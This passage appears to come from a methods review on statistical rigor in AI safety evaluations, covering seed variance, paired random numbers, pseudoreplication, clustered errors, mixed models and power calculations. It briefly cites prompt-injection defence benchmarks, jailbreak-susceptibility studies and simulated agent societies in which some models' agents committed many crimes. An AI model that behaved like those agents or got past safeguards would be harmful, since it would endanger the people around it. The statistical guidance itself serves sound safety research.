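Only 5 of 18 combinations of model and defence passed the test. It is very strict because it counts changes that cancel out as if they had all gone the same way. Without a defence, Qwen3-32B's success rate varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds, yet a drop of at least 16 points failed the test. So failing the test is not evidence that a defence does nothing.

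Comparing two seeds captures only part of the instability. The warning's effect on Llama passes the test, but it would fail if the margin were based on the largest change between any two seeds. Passing also doesn't show that the agent became safer. In 69% of the attacks that the warning stopped on Mistral-Nemo-12B, the agent called no tool at all.

### Finding small effects by averaging

To detect smaller effects, Bounite and Iklassov replaced the benchmark's tool order with one generated from a key, a random number that gives every case its own shuffled order. With the key fixed, changing the hash seed no longer altered a single verdict for any of the seven models. Changing the key still did, but a researcher can draw several keys at random and average the results. If the cases vary independently, the standard deviation that the keys add to the average success rate is

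√(share of cases on which two keys disagree ÷ (2 × cases × keys))

For Llama-3.1-8B, two keys disagree on 13.6% of the 400 cases. This gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points for one key and 0.5 points for an average over eight keys.

They tested this approach with effects of known size. They randomly divided twelve runs of Llama-3.1-8B into two groups of six and marked a random set of attacks as failures throughout one group. They then compared the difference between the groups' averages with the differences from all 924 ways of dividing the runs. This test detected a planted 3-point effect in all 2,000 repetitions, while a standard test on a single run from each group detected it in 29.5%. For a 2-point effect, the figures were 74.5% and 12.8%.

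Some of this gain comes from using twelve runs instead of two. All the repetitions reused the same twelve runs of one model, so the detection rates may not apply elsewhere, but they show how easily a comparison of single runs can miss a real effect. TARE's stricter margin test attributed none of the planted effects, even at 10 points.

Averaging over keys also showed that repeating the task protects Llama-3.1-8B. In a test planned in advance, the attack success rate was lower with this defence under all eight new keys, by 4.8 points on average (p = 0.016). Both conditions used the same eight keys, because different keys could have given one condition more favourable tool orders. Even without any defence, the attack success rate against Llama was 1.6 points higher under one set of six keys than under another.

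### Common random numbers

Giving two conditions the same random draws is known as using *common random numbers*. Luck that affects both conditions equally cancels when the researcher subtracts one result from the other. If X and Y are the outcomes for one seed with the mechanism off and on, the variance of their difference is

Var(Y − X) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive when seeds that give high outcomes in one condition also tend to do so in the other. If both conditions have variance σ² and their correlation across seeds is ρ, the average difference over n seeds has variance

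2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

Independent seeds give a correlation of 0 and a variance of 2σ²/n. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance to 0.4σ²/n, so one fifth of the runs gives the same precision.

Sharma (2025) paired seeds in a simulated economy where a government learns its tax policy (*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*). Sharma trained the government with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The correlations between the two conditions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the outcome and the government's goal. In one comparison, basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Taking the difference between conditions within each seed gave a 95% interval from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as unrelated gave an interval from −0.097 to +0.018, which includes zero. Without pairing, the analysis would have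 needed about 20 times as many runs for the same precision (calculated here from the published intervals).

SWARM uses the same five seeds in every cell, but its tables report only the mean and standard deviation of each cell. Readers can't benefit from the pairing because they can't calculate the difference between two cells for each seed. Publishing the five separate results for each cell would let them do so.

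If toxicity has a standard deviation of 0.0117 in both cells, as it does under strict governance, an unpaired 95% interval for the difference extends about 0.017 to each side. Pairing could reduce this to 0.009 if the correlation is 0.8. However, five differences give a less reliable estimate of the noise than ten separate runs, so the multiplier from the t-distribution rises from 2.31 to 2.78. With five seeds, pairing therefore narrows the interval only if the correlation is above about 0.3 (all calculated here).

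### How random streams fall out of step

Two runs started from the same seed get the same sequence of random numbers, but they may use those numbers for different events. In an invented example, each active agent draws two numbers per step, one to decide whether to accept an offer and one to set the quality of its work. Agent B accepts if the number for that decision is below 0.20.

| Next random number | Circuit breaker off | Circuit breaker has frozen A |
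|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | A's decision | B's decision: refuse |
| 0.75 | A's quality | B's quality (not used) |
| 0.10 | B's decision: accept | C's decision |
| 0.55 | B's quality | C's quality |

The breaker did nothing to B, but B's decision changed because A no longer used the first two numbers. Every later event in the run also gets a different number. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes the same problem in simulated epidemics. If a vaccine prevents one person's infection, the program no longer draws that person's incubation time, and the next person gets the number instead.

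The average effect over many seeds is still correct, because the shifted numbers are just as random as the original ones. But the two runs no longer use the same random numbers for the same events, so the correlation between their results falls. It can become negative, in which case pairing gives a noisier estimate than independent seeds would.

Buffalo and colleagues suggest a placebo check. A vaccine that never works should leave every outcome unchanged, even if the program draws a random number to decide whether it worked. If outcomes change, the random number streams are no longer aligned. Passing the check doesn't prove that the streams will stay aligned when the vaccine works, because preventing an infection also removes the draws that would have followed it.

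Auditing in SWARM may have this problem. Charging agents for harm left average toxicity identical to the last printed digit, but raising the audit probability from 0 to 0.25 changed it by 0.0011, even though the scripted agents don't respond to fines. Deciding whether to audit takes a random draw, which could shift all the later ones. The change could also be a real effect of auditing, because violations found by audits may trip the circuit breaker. Running audits with no fines and no recorded violations would help distinguish these explanations.

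### Giving each event its own draw

The solution is to make each random number depend on the event that uses it. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) give every type of decision its own stream of numbers. At each time step, the program moves every stream to a new starting position that depends only on the seed and the step. Each agent then takes the number from its own fixed slot in the stream, so removing one agent doesn't change the numbers the others get.

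Buffalo and colleagues instead calculate each number directly from the seed and a label for the event. In SWARM, this could look like

draw = f(42, "accept offer", agent B, epoch 3, step 7)

If the breaker freezes agent A, the program never requests A's random numbers, and the other agents' numbers stay the same. The label must be unique to the event and must not include anything the mechanism can change, such as current toxicity.

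Choosing labels takes judgement. Suppose that freezing A makes B meet C instead of A. A label for B's third meeting of the day gives B the same random number with either partner, whereas a label for the pair gives the meeting with C a new one. The first label cancels more noise but assumes that luck in a meeting doesn't depend on the partner.

Klein and colleagues compared their method with simulations that reused seeds but drew all their numbers from one shared stream:

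| Simulated intervention | Outcome | Coverage | Fewer runs needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention of severe bleeding after childbirth | Maternal deaths | 10% | 38-fold |
| Prevention of severe bleeding after childbirth | Maternal deaths | 90% | 3-fold |
| Vaccination | Infections | 5% | More than 10-fold |
| Vaccination | Infections | 90% | About 20% fewer |

The savings are largest when the intervention changes little, because most events then happen in both runs. They also shrink over time. In a simulation of HIV prevention, estimating the number of infections averted took 24 times fewer runs with this method after 5 years, but only 1.4 times fewer after 50. Aligned streams should help most with safety mechanisms that rarely act, whose small effects would otherwise be hard to detect, and much less with a circuit breaker that stops most trading early in the run. Adapting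 an existing simulator to use aligned streams can take considerable work.

### Pairing runs of language models

Language models can share random draws too. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave two models the same random numbers for choosing each token. If both models assign the same probabilities to the next token, they choose the same one. Two identical models would therefore give identical answers, whereas independent sampling could make one look better by luck. On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, sharing the random numbers reduced the number of samples needed for a comparison by up to 75%.

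Sharing random numbers between conditions requires control over the sampling, and it works best when the models are similar. A safety mechanism that adds a sentence to an agent's prompt may soon change the text the agent generates, and from then on the shared numbers apply to different choices. In a long simulation with many agents, most of the benefit could disappear after a few rounds. A team can measure the correlation between conditions in a small pilot before relying on it.

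When the server doesn't let researchers control sampling, they can still pair the conditions they control. *ERRAND* runs both conditions for each seed on the same machine and compares them within that seed. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* did set a seed in its experiments on the inner workings of models, where it compared 60 pairs of runs with and without an intervention for each model and layer.

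### Variation between training runs

Results can also depend on the training seed, as Mendi and Bent's three conflicting training runs showed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that they seemed to come from different algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) showed that comparisons based on a handful of training runs were often unreliable, and recommended reporting intervals instead of single scores.

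Safety training has the same problem. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful with every seed, so the direction of the effect is clear. But a researcher who compared two training methods with one run each could easily mistake a gap of 0.05 due to the seed for an improvement.

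The number of seeds a study needs depends on the size of the effect. *DACE* (2026), which trains an attacking and a defending model against each other, repeated the training for its own method and a rival method with three seeds each, but for only one of its three models. The main differences in safety were 10 to 100 times larger than the spread between seeds. Differences in how well the models handled harmless requests were within the noise, and *DACE* makes no claim about which method handles them better.

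Many studies lack the resources for even this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained 104 combinations of model and dataset once each, and notes that its intervals therefore omit variation between training runs. *SHARD* (2026), another safety-training method, kept the trained model fixed and sampled five answers to each of 50 prompts. This sampling measures how much one model's answers vary, and *SHARD* acknowledges that it can't replace repeated training.

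A model's original training, before any safety training, also matters. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models. The DataDecide project had pretrained three models on each of 25 data collections, and Chang and colleagues safety-trained each model twice, with different seeds. They then measured how often the models failed to refuse harmful requests disguised to get past their safeguards. The pretraining data explained 49% of the variance in this rate, the pretraining run 32% and the safety-training seed 19%, though all three estimates are imprecise. A comparison of two data collections using one model from each would contradict the result from the full set of models 23.4% of the time.

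Even reusing a pretraining seed didn't reproduce a model. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same starting weights and data order. They compared which prompts got past each model's safeguards, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement. Models from repeated runs with the same seed correlated at 0.84, barely higher than the 0.81 for different seeds. Models that shared a single pretraining run correlated at 0.99. Small computational differences during pretraining apparently matter almost as much as a new seed.

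An estimate of the average across models trained on the same data would have about twice the standard error if it came from six safety-trained models built on one pretrained model rather than six each built on a separate pretraining run (calculated here from the published variance shares). Few safety teams can afford to repeat pretraining. If they start from one released model, repeating only the safety training is enough to support a conclusion about that model, but not about other models trained on the same data.

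## What counts as one independent observation

Like safety-trained models built on one pretrained model, agents in one simulated population aren't independent. The agents trade with each other, read each other's messages and react to the same events, so 100 agents in one run aren't 100 independent observations. Counting them separately makes results look more precise than they are. Ecologists call this mistake *pseudoreplication*, a term Stuart Hurlbert introduced in 1984.

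The *independent unit* is the smallest part of an experiment whose outcome the other parts don't affect. If each agent works alone in its own copy of the environment, the unit is the agent. If agents share a market, a message board or a queue for jobs, the unit is usually the whole run.

### The cost of sharing a run

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures how alike agents in the same run are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between runs:

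ICC = between-run variance ÷ (between-run variance + within-run variance)

At 0, agents in the same run are no more alike than agents from different runs. At 1, they all have the same outcome. With m agents per run, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent agents by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Suppose a study has 8 runs with 8 agents each and an ICC of 0.5. The design effect is 4.5, so the 64 agents give as much information as about 14 independent ones. A standard error calculated as if all 64 were independent is too small by a factor of √4.5, or about 2.1. If the mechanism had no effect, a test using that standard error would give a significant result about 36% of the time instead of 5%.

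Putting more agents in each run adds little information. Even with 1,000 agents in each of the 8 runs, the 8,000 agents would provide only as much information as 16 independent ones. Doubling the number of runs would double the information.

Even a small correlation between steps in the same run matters when runs are long. A SWARM run has 300 time steps, so five runs have 1,500. If steps in the same run had an ICC of 0.05, the 1,500 steps would carry about as much information as 94 independent steps. Aiersilan and Savitt avoid this problem by calculating their standard deviations across seeds, so each run counts once.

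The ICC can also be negative. When agents compete for a fixed number of jobs, a job taken by one agent is unavailable to the others, so run averages vary less than they would if the agents were independent.

At the other extreme, a whole population can give one answer. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, 25 agents discussed a contested topic for ten rounds, and in 53 of 108 group runs every agent that held a stance finished on the same side. Asking all 25 which side they supported would then reveal little more than asking one. The study also ran the same agents alone, seeing only their own earlier replies. Opinions varied less in the group than among the solo agents in 98 of the 108 comparisons, although the solo agents also lost 44% of their variance on average. The 108 comparisons aren't fully independent either, because each solo run is the reference for three group runs. There are only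 36 separate combinations of model, topic and seed (calculated here from the published run counts).

### Eight clones and a questionnaire

In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu tested how interaction changes agents that start as copies of each other. In each run, eight agents based on the same Qwen model had to divide a budget, either $10 million in community grants (the Greenfield scenario) or $5 million for a firm's transition to AI (Riverton).

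In the main condition, half the agents read one briefing and half read another. They then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, in two groups that had no contact with each other. Before and after, every agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. *Drift* is the sum of the absolute changes in five personality traits, averaged over the eight agents so that each run gives one number.

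| Condition | Runs per scenario | Drift in Greenfield | Drift in Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefings and 30 rounds of conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Briefings and 30 rounds of private writing | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefings only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Conversation without briefings | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| Neither | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

The last two rows are calculated here from the published differences. Agents drifted even when nothing happened to them, because the model answers the questionnaire a little differently each time.

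Among agents with briefings, conversation raised drift by 0.917 in Greenfield (exact p = 0.0008) and 0.912 in Riverton (exact p = 0.0039), or about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire at temperature zero, agents with only a briefing gave the same answers both times, but agents that had talked still drifted by 1.23 and 1.09.

The p-values come from a *permutation test*, which compares the actual labelling of the runs with every other possible one. There are 1,287 ways to label 8 of the 13 runs as conversations. In Greenfield, only the actual labelling gives a difference as large as 0.917, so the p-value is 1/1,287. In Riverton, five labellings give a difference of at least 0.912 in one direction or the other, so the p-value is 5/1,287. Both counts were calculated here from the published run averages.

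Zheng and colleagues also report the p-values they would have obtained by counting agents:

| Comparison | Difference in drift | p, counting agents | p, counting runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of conversation, Greenfield | +0.917 | below 0.0000001 | 0.0008 |
| Effect of conversation, Riverton | +0.912 | below 0.000001 | 0.0039 |
| Effect of briefings alone, Greenfield | −0.425 | 0.014 | 0.125 |
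| Briefings and conversation against neither, Riverton | +0.646 | 0.002 | 0.055 |
| Effect of briefings on agents that talk, Greenfield | −0.733 | 0.004 | 0.0008 |

The main finding is significant whether agents or runs are counted as observations, but two others are significant only if agents are counted. In the last row, counting runs gives the lower p-value, which can happen when run averages vary less than averages of independent agents would.

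The private-writing condition tests whether drift occurs without other agents. Each agent made as many calls to the model as in the conversations but had no partner. Writing alone produced about three quarters of the increase in drift (calculated here). The remaining increase, 0.23 in Greenfield and 0.20 in Riverton, was not statistically significant (p = 0.143 and 0.392). The experiment therefore shows that 30 rounds of generating text change an agent, but it does not establish how much partners add.

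Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population is one replicate, however many agents it contains. This rule is right because agents that talk to each other can affect each other's outcomes, but the measured intraclass correlations (ICCs) don't establish it. The ICC was −0.079 and 0.034 in the conversation runs, and 0.129 and 0.043 in the runs with only briefings, where the agents never met. These estimates are imprecise with five to eight runs, and the two separate groups in each conversation run may have moved in different directions. A low ICC on one questionnaire also doesn't rule out a high one for crime or trade.

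### One world per model

Emergence World, a simulated society from the startup Emergence AI, shows what a study loses when it has one run per condition. In May 2026, the company reported on five worlds with ten agents each, planned to last 15 days. Four of them used a single model, and the fifth mixed several. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, gives these results for the single-model worlds:

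| Model | Crimes | How long the world lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 15 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Under 4 days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 15 days |

Each row is a single observation, so the study has no measure of how much a second Claude world would differ from the first. In a permutation test on one run each of two models, there are only two ways to assign the labels. Both give a difference of the same size, so the two-sided p-value is 1 whatever the crime counts are.

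An early event can change the rest of a run. If one agent burns down a building or dies, the other nine face different conditions afterwards. Runs of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town with identical setups differed by as many as 33 crimes. A gap as large as 683 crimes to 0 probably does reflect a difference between the models, but that judgement depends on evidence from other experiments. The gap between GPT-5-mini's two crimes and Claude's none could easily be due to chance.

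The totals also depend on how long each world lasted. Grok's agents committed at least 46 crimes a day and Gemini's about 46 (calculated here), so the large difference between their totals comes from Grok's world ending early.

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* treats each simulation run as one observation. It simulated 30 days of a technology forum 30 times with different seeds, calculated confidence intervals across the runs, and compared the runs with 30 separate 30-day windows from Voat, a real forum. The runs are independent, but the windows all come from one forum's history, where the same users and arguments can carry over from month to month. A confidence interval based on the 30 windows may therefore be too narrow.

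### Eighty agents, perhaps in one market

Whether a statistical test can count each agent as an independent observation depends on details that papers often omit. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of a planning system for agents in an artificial economy, with 80 agents per version. In one task, agents had to make high-tech goods while looking after their health. Agents with the full planner reached an average education score of 20.9, compared with 6.4 for agents whose planner lacked one component. The analysis of this difference treated all 160 agents as independent and gave a p-value below 0.00000001.

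Agents on the public platform affect each other. An automated market sets prices so that the number of items in stock multiplied by the coins in reserve stays constant. If a market holds 100 chips and 10,000 coins, a chip costs about 100 coins. An agent that buys ten pays 1,111 coins, and the price for the next buyer rises to 123. An agent's net worth includes its goods at market prices, so one agent's purchase can change the measured wealth of every agent that owns chips. An agent's access to better jobs also depends on its education relative to everyone else's.

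Fan and colleagues don't say whether the 80 agents in an experiment shared one market or each had their own. If each had its own, each version had 80 independent units. If they shared one, each version was run only once, and the p-value applies only to the agents in those runs. They describe their comparisons as "within-batch" and list replication across seeds as a next step, which suggests that the agents may have shared a run.

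Readers can still calculate how strong the correlation would have to be to make a result non-significant. With 80 agents per group, the difference in education would stay significant up to an ICC of about 0.33. In another task, the full planner raised average net worth by 76,211 coins, but an ICC of about 0.02 would make that difference non-significant. Both thresholds were calculated here from the published means and standard deviations, using a normal approximation. The education result is therefore fairly convincing even if the agents shared a market, but the net-worth result isn't.

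### Averaging each run

The simplest valid analysis reduces each run to one number and compares those numbers. When all runs have the same number of agents, the estimated effect is the same as in an agent-level analysis, and only the uncertainty changes. A t-test works well if the run averages are roughly normally distributed. A permutation test is safer for outcomes as uneven as the crime counts in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town.

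Permutation tests need enough runs to produce a low p-value. Zheng and colleagues repeated their main comparison in five other models with three runs per condition. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the two-sided p-value for one model in one scenario can't be below 2/20 = 0.10. All five models showed more drift with conversation when averaged over the two scenarios, which would happen by chance one time in 32.

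When two conditions share seeds, a permutation test swaps the labels within each pair. Five pairs allow 32 combinations, so the lowest two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. A study with SWARM's five seeds could not reach significance at the 0.05 level with this test, but one with six could.

Averaging each run into one value also avoids treating correlated steps as independent. Suppose toxicity at each step has a correlation of 0.9 with toxicity at the previous step, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each additional step. Then 300 steps measure that run's long-term average about as precisely as 16 independent steps would, and they still can't show how a different run would have gone.

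### Clustered standard errors

Sometimes researchers need to keep the agents in the analysis, for example to compare honest and deceptive agents or because runs differ in size. *Clustered standard errors* allow for correlation within each run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for the average of n scores:

clustered SE = √(ordinary SE² + sum of products ÷ n²)

The analyst takes every pair of different agents in the same run, counted in both orders, and multiplies their deviations from the overall average. The product is positive when both agents are above average or both are below. If the scores of agents in a run are unrelated, the products cancel out and the formula gives the ordinary standard error. If all agents in a run have the same score, the result is about the same as treating each run as one observation.

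Miller applied the formula to tests of language models, where several questions may share a text. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP and 1.10 times on RACE-H, both reading-comprehension tests. On MGSM, which asks each of 250 maths problems in ten languages, it was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so the 2,500 answers gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones (calculated here).

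Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's work, recommends clustering on the unit of randomization. In a simulation, this is whatever the researcher assigned to have the mechanism or not. If a circuit breaker covers a whole market, the unit is the run. Audits are harder because a researcher could audit a random half of the traders in each run, which would make the trader the unit. But cheats might then move to unaudited partners, so harm would fall in the audited half and rise in the other. Comparing the halves would overstate the benefit of audits. Clustering wouldn't correct this bias, but comparing whole runs with and without audits would.

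Repeated attempts at a task also form clusters. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents up to 64 times on each question and found ICCs between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a test of agents that use tools. They show that a fixed budget gives a more precise estimate when it is spent on more questions with fewer attempts at each. If questions vary five times as much as attempts, trying 100 questions four times each gives a 68% lower standard error than trying 10 questions 40 times each. For the same reason, adding more runs is better than adding more agents to each run.

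However, their paper also recommends a simpler standard error that divides by the total number of attempts. Using it to draw conclusions about untested questions treats repeated attempts at the same question as independent. With 64 attempts per question and an ICC of 0.5, the standard error would be about 5.7 times too small (calculated here).

### Mixed and hierarchical models

A *mixed model* estimates the sources of variation separately instead of only correcting the standard error. *Fixed effects* are the quantities the researcher wants to know, such as the effect of auditing. *Random effects* are chance shifts shared by all observations in a group, such as a single run, and the model estimates how much these shifts vary between groups.

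*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, applied generalized mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three tests. Generalized mixed models can also handle outcomes such as right or wrong. For accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, they gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages did. The extra precision depends on further assumptions about, for example, the distribution of question difficulty. Analysts can partly check these assumptions against the data.

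NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, shows why separating the variance is useful. The tested models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one about small data tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On the fallacy task, the questions were more alike, but answers to the same question varied more. In a simulation, the same split shows whether a mechanism's results vary mostly between runs or between agents within a run.

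*Hierarchical Bayesian models* have the same structure but also need a *prior*, a distribution describing which values are plausible before the data come in. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a software package developed at the UK AI Security Institute for fitting these models, and recommend it especially when each evaluation has fewer than 20 data points.

Its main advantage with small samples is *partial pooling*, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the overall average. Suppose audits change toxicity by −0.02 on average over many scenarios, but by −0.06 in one scenario, where the standard error is 0.02. If the true effects vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.01, the model keeps only a fifth of that scenario's distance from the average:

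0.01² ÷ (0.01² + 0.02²) = 0.2

The pooled estimate is therefore −0.02 − 0.2 × 0.04 = −0.028. Much of the extreme result was probably noise.

### A model for a factorial study

Suppose a team crosses audits (A) and a circuit breaker (B), each on or off, in seven SWARM scenarios with five seeds each. This takes 4 × 7 × 5 = 140 runs. With "off" coded as −½ and "on" as +½, a suitable model for the average toxicity of each run is

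toxicity = β₀ + β₁A + β₂B + β₃AB + s + aA + bB + d + e

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | Average toxicity over all conditions |
| β₁, β₂ | Main effects of audits and the breaker |
| β₃ | Interaction between them |
| s | How far this scenario's toxicity is from the average |
| a, b | How far each mechanism's effect in this scenario is from its average effect |
| d | Luck shared by the four runs with the same seed in this scenario |
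| e | Remaining variation in a single run |

The β terms are fixed effects. The others are random effects, which the model assumes come from normal distributions with a mean of zero. In lme4, a package for the statistical language R, the formula is

`toxicity ~ A * B + (1 + A + B || scenario) + (1 | scenario:seed)`

The last term treats seed 42 in one scenario as unrelated to seed 42 in another, because the scenarios use the random numbers for different events. If the data have one row per agent instead of one per run, the model also needs a random effect for the run to avoid pseudoreplication.

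The terms a and b are easy to forget but can dominate the uncertainty. The main effect of audits has a standard error of

√(variance of a ÷ 7 + variance of e ÷ 35)

If the scenario term a has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the seed term e has one of 0.012, the standard error over seven scenarios with 5 seeds each is 0.0078. Using 50 seeds per scenario would lower it only to 0.0076. Omitting a would give 0.0020, which is correct only for conclusions about the average over these seven scenarios, not about similar scenarios.

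### Too few clusters

All these methods have to estimate how much clusters vary, and they do so poorly when there are only a few clusters. With five runs of equal size, Miller's formula gives a standard error about 11% smaller than the usual one for five run averages. Analysts often multiply this standard error by 1.96, although the correct multiplier for five runs is 2.78. The resulting "95%" interval would capture the true mean only about 85% of the time (calculated here for normal data). Statistical software offers corrections, but a common guideline is still to use at least 20 to 50 clusters. With fewer, a t-test or permutation test on run averages is more trustworthy.

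Seven scenarios are also few for the mixed model. Even with no other noise, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of a would run from 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate. Software sometimes estimates this standard deviation as exactly zero, which has the same effect as omitting the term. A simple check is to calculate the effect of audits separately in each scenario and run a t-test on the seven results. If the mixed model gives a much narrower interval than this test, the team should find out why before relying on it.

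Bayesian models still produce estimates from very small samples, but the prior then has more influence. In the partial-pooling example, raising the standard deviation between scenarios from 0.01 to 0.04 would change the estimate from −0.028 to −0.052. A handful of scenarios may be too few to tell which standard deviation is closer to the truth, so the team should refit the model with wider and narrower priors and report how much the answer changes. With only one run per condition, the data can't separate the mechanism's effect from random variation between runs, so all the information about that variation would have to come from the prior.

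## How many runs are needed

Once a team knows its independent unit, it can calculate how many units to run. To do this, the team needs the standard deviation of single runs, the smallest effect of interest, and the study's *power*, which is its chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. Most researchers aim for a power of 80%.

### The formula for two conditions

Let σ be the standard deviation of single runs, δ the smallest effect of interest and n the number of runs in each condition. The difference between the two means has a standard error of

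SE = σ√(2/n)

A two-sided test at the 0.05 level calls a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is δ, the observed differences scatter around δ, and 80% of them are larger than δ − 0.84 SE. For a power of 80%, that point has to coincide with the threshold for significance:

δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE

Substituting the standard error and solving for n gives

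n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/δ²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of runs. Raising the power to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and adds about a third.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* provides a realistic value for σ. It reports ten runs of each of 12 setups on 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. The setups combined three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings. The standard deviation of a setup's success rate between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. With σ = 1.5, the formula gives 8.8 runs per condition for a 2-point change and 35.3 for a 1-point change, which round up to the 9 and 36 runs in the study's table.

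The formula assumes that the team knows σ. For some large improvements, the same table gives a sample size of one run per condition, which is too few to estimate σ. A t-test, which allows for the uncertainty in σ, needs about one more run per condition than the formula gives, so detecting the 2-point change takes 10 runs per condition. The correction matters most in very small studies. For a 5-point change with σ = 1.5, the formula gives two runs per condition, but a t-test has a power of only 45% with two runs and 86% with three (calculated here).

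Pilot estimates of σ are rough too. If ten runs give a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% interval for σ is 1.0 to 2.7, and the number of runs needed for a 2-point change could be from 5 to 30 (calculated here). It is safer to plan with a value from the upper part of that interval.

σ must also describe independent units, since shared sources inflate it through the design effect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this for tests of 100 maths problems. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. Detecting the same difference would take about 12 times as many tests of the second kind (calculated here).

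When two conditions share their seeds, the relevant quantity is the standard deviation s of the difference within a pair. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, suggests estimating s from a pilot of about ten seeds and then running

n ≈ 8/(δ/s)²

pairs. With σ = 1.5 and a correlation of 0.8 between conditions, s is 0.95, and a 1-point change takes 8 pairs, or 10 after the small-sample correction. Without pairing it takes 36 runs in each condition. One caption in the tutorial puts the requirement for a difference of 0.2 standard deviations at nearly 80 pairs. This must be a mistake, because the formula gives 200, and 80 pairs would have a power of only 43% (calculated here).

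### The smallest effect a study can detect

Often the budget fixes the number of runs, and the formula then works in reverse. The *minimum detectable effect* is the effect that a given design would detect with 80% power:

δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n)

In SWARM's strict-governance cell, the standard deviation of toxicity is 0.0117. With five seeds per setting and no pairing, the minimum detectable effect is 0.021, or 0.024 with a t-test. A change of 0.02, the smallest effect of interest in the marketplace example, would have a 66% chance of reaching significance. Seven seeds would raise this above 80%. Detecting effects as small as the other thresholds in that example would take about 540 runs per setting for 0.002 and about 5.4 million for 0.00002 (all calculated here).

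Results from Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town vary much more between runs, and detecting a mechanism that halved crime there would take around 140 runs per condition (calculated here). This estimate is rough because the standard deviation comes from three runs and crime counts are far from normally distributed.

More seeds don't help once another source of variation dominates. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, had ten language models play five two-player games against each other. When they compared two models, both had faced the same M opponents, with K seeds against each. Their minimum detectable effect is

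δ = 2.80 × √[(ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K)/M]

where σ₁ and σ₂ describe how much each model's score varies between seeds, and ω describes how much the gap between the models varies between opponents. Adding seeds shrinks only the σ terms, so δ can never fall below 2.80ω/√M. With their eight shared opponents, this limit is about as large as ω itself, and a t-test with so few opponents would raise it by another 17% (calculated here). The share of model pairs that they could tell apart stopped growing at around 150 seeds, and some games never yielded detectable differences even with 300. In one of these games, Colonel Blotto, nearly all the models divided their forces evenly, so there was little difference to find.

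### Main effects and interactions

In a factorial design with N runs in total, half the runs have a given mechanism on and half have it off. The standard error of its main effect is 2σ/√N, and the required total is

N = 4(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² ≈ 31.4σ²/δ²

This is the same total as in the two-condition formula, but it covers every mechanism in the design.

An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it depends on four group means with N/4 runs each. Each mean has a variance of 4σ²/N, and the four variances add up to 16σ²/N. The standard error is therefore 4σ/√N, twice that of a main effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many runs, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, it takes sixteen times as many.

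For example, a filter might reduce harm by 5 points on its own and by 3 points when a second filter is also on. Its main effect is 4 points and the interaction is 2. If single runs vary by 4 points, detecting the main effect takes 32 runs and detecting the interaction takes 504. A study with only 32 runs would detect the interaction about 11% of the time, so failing to find one would be very weak evidence that none exists.

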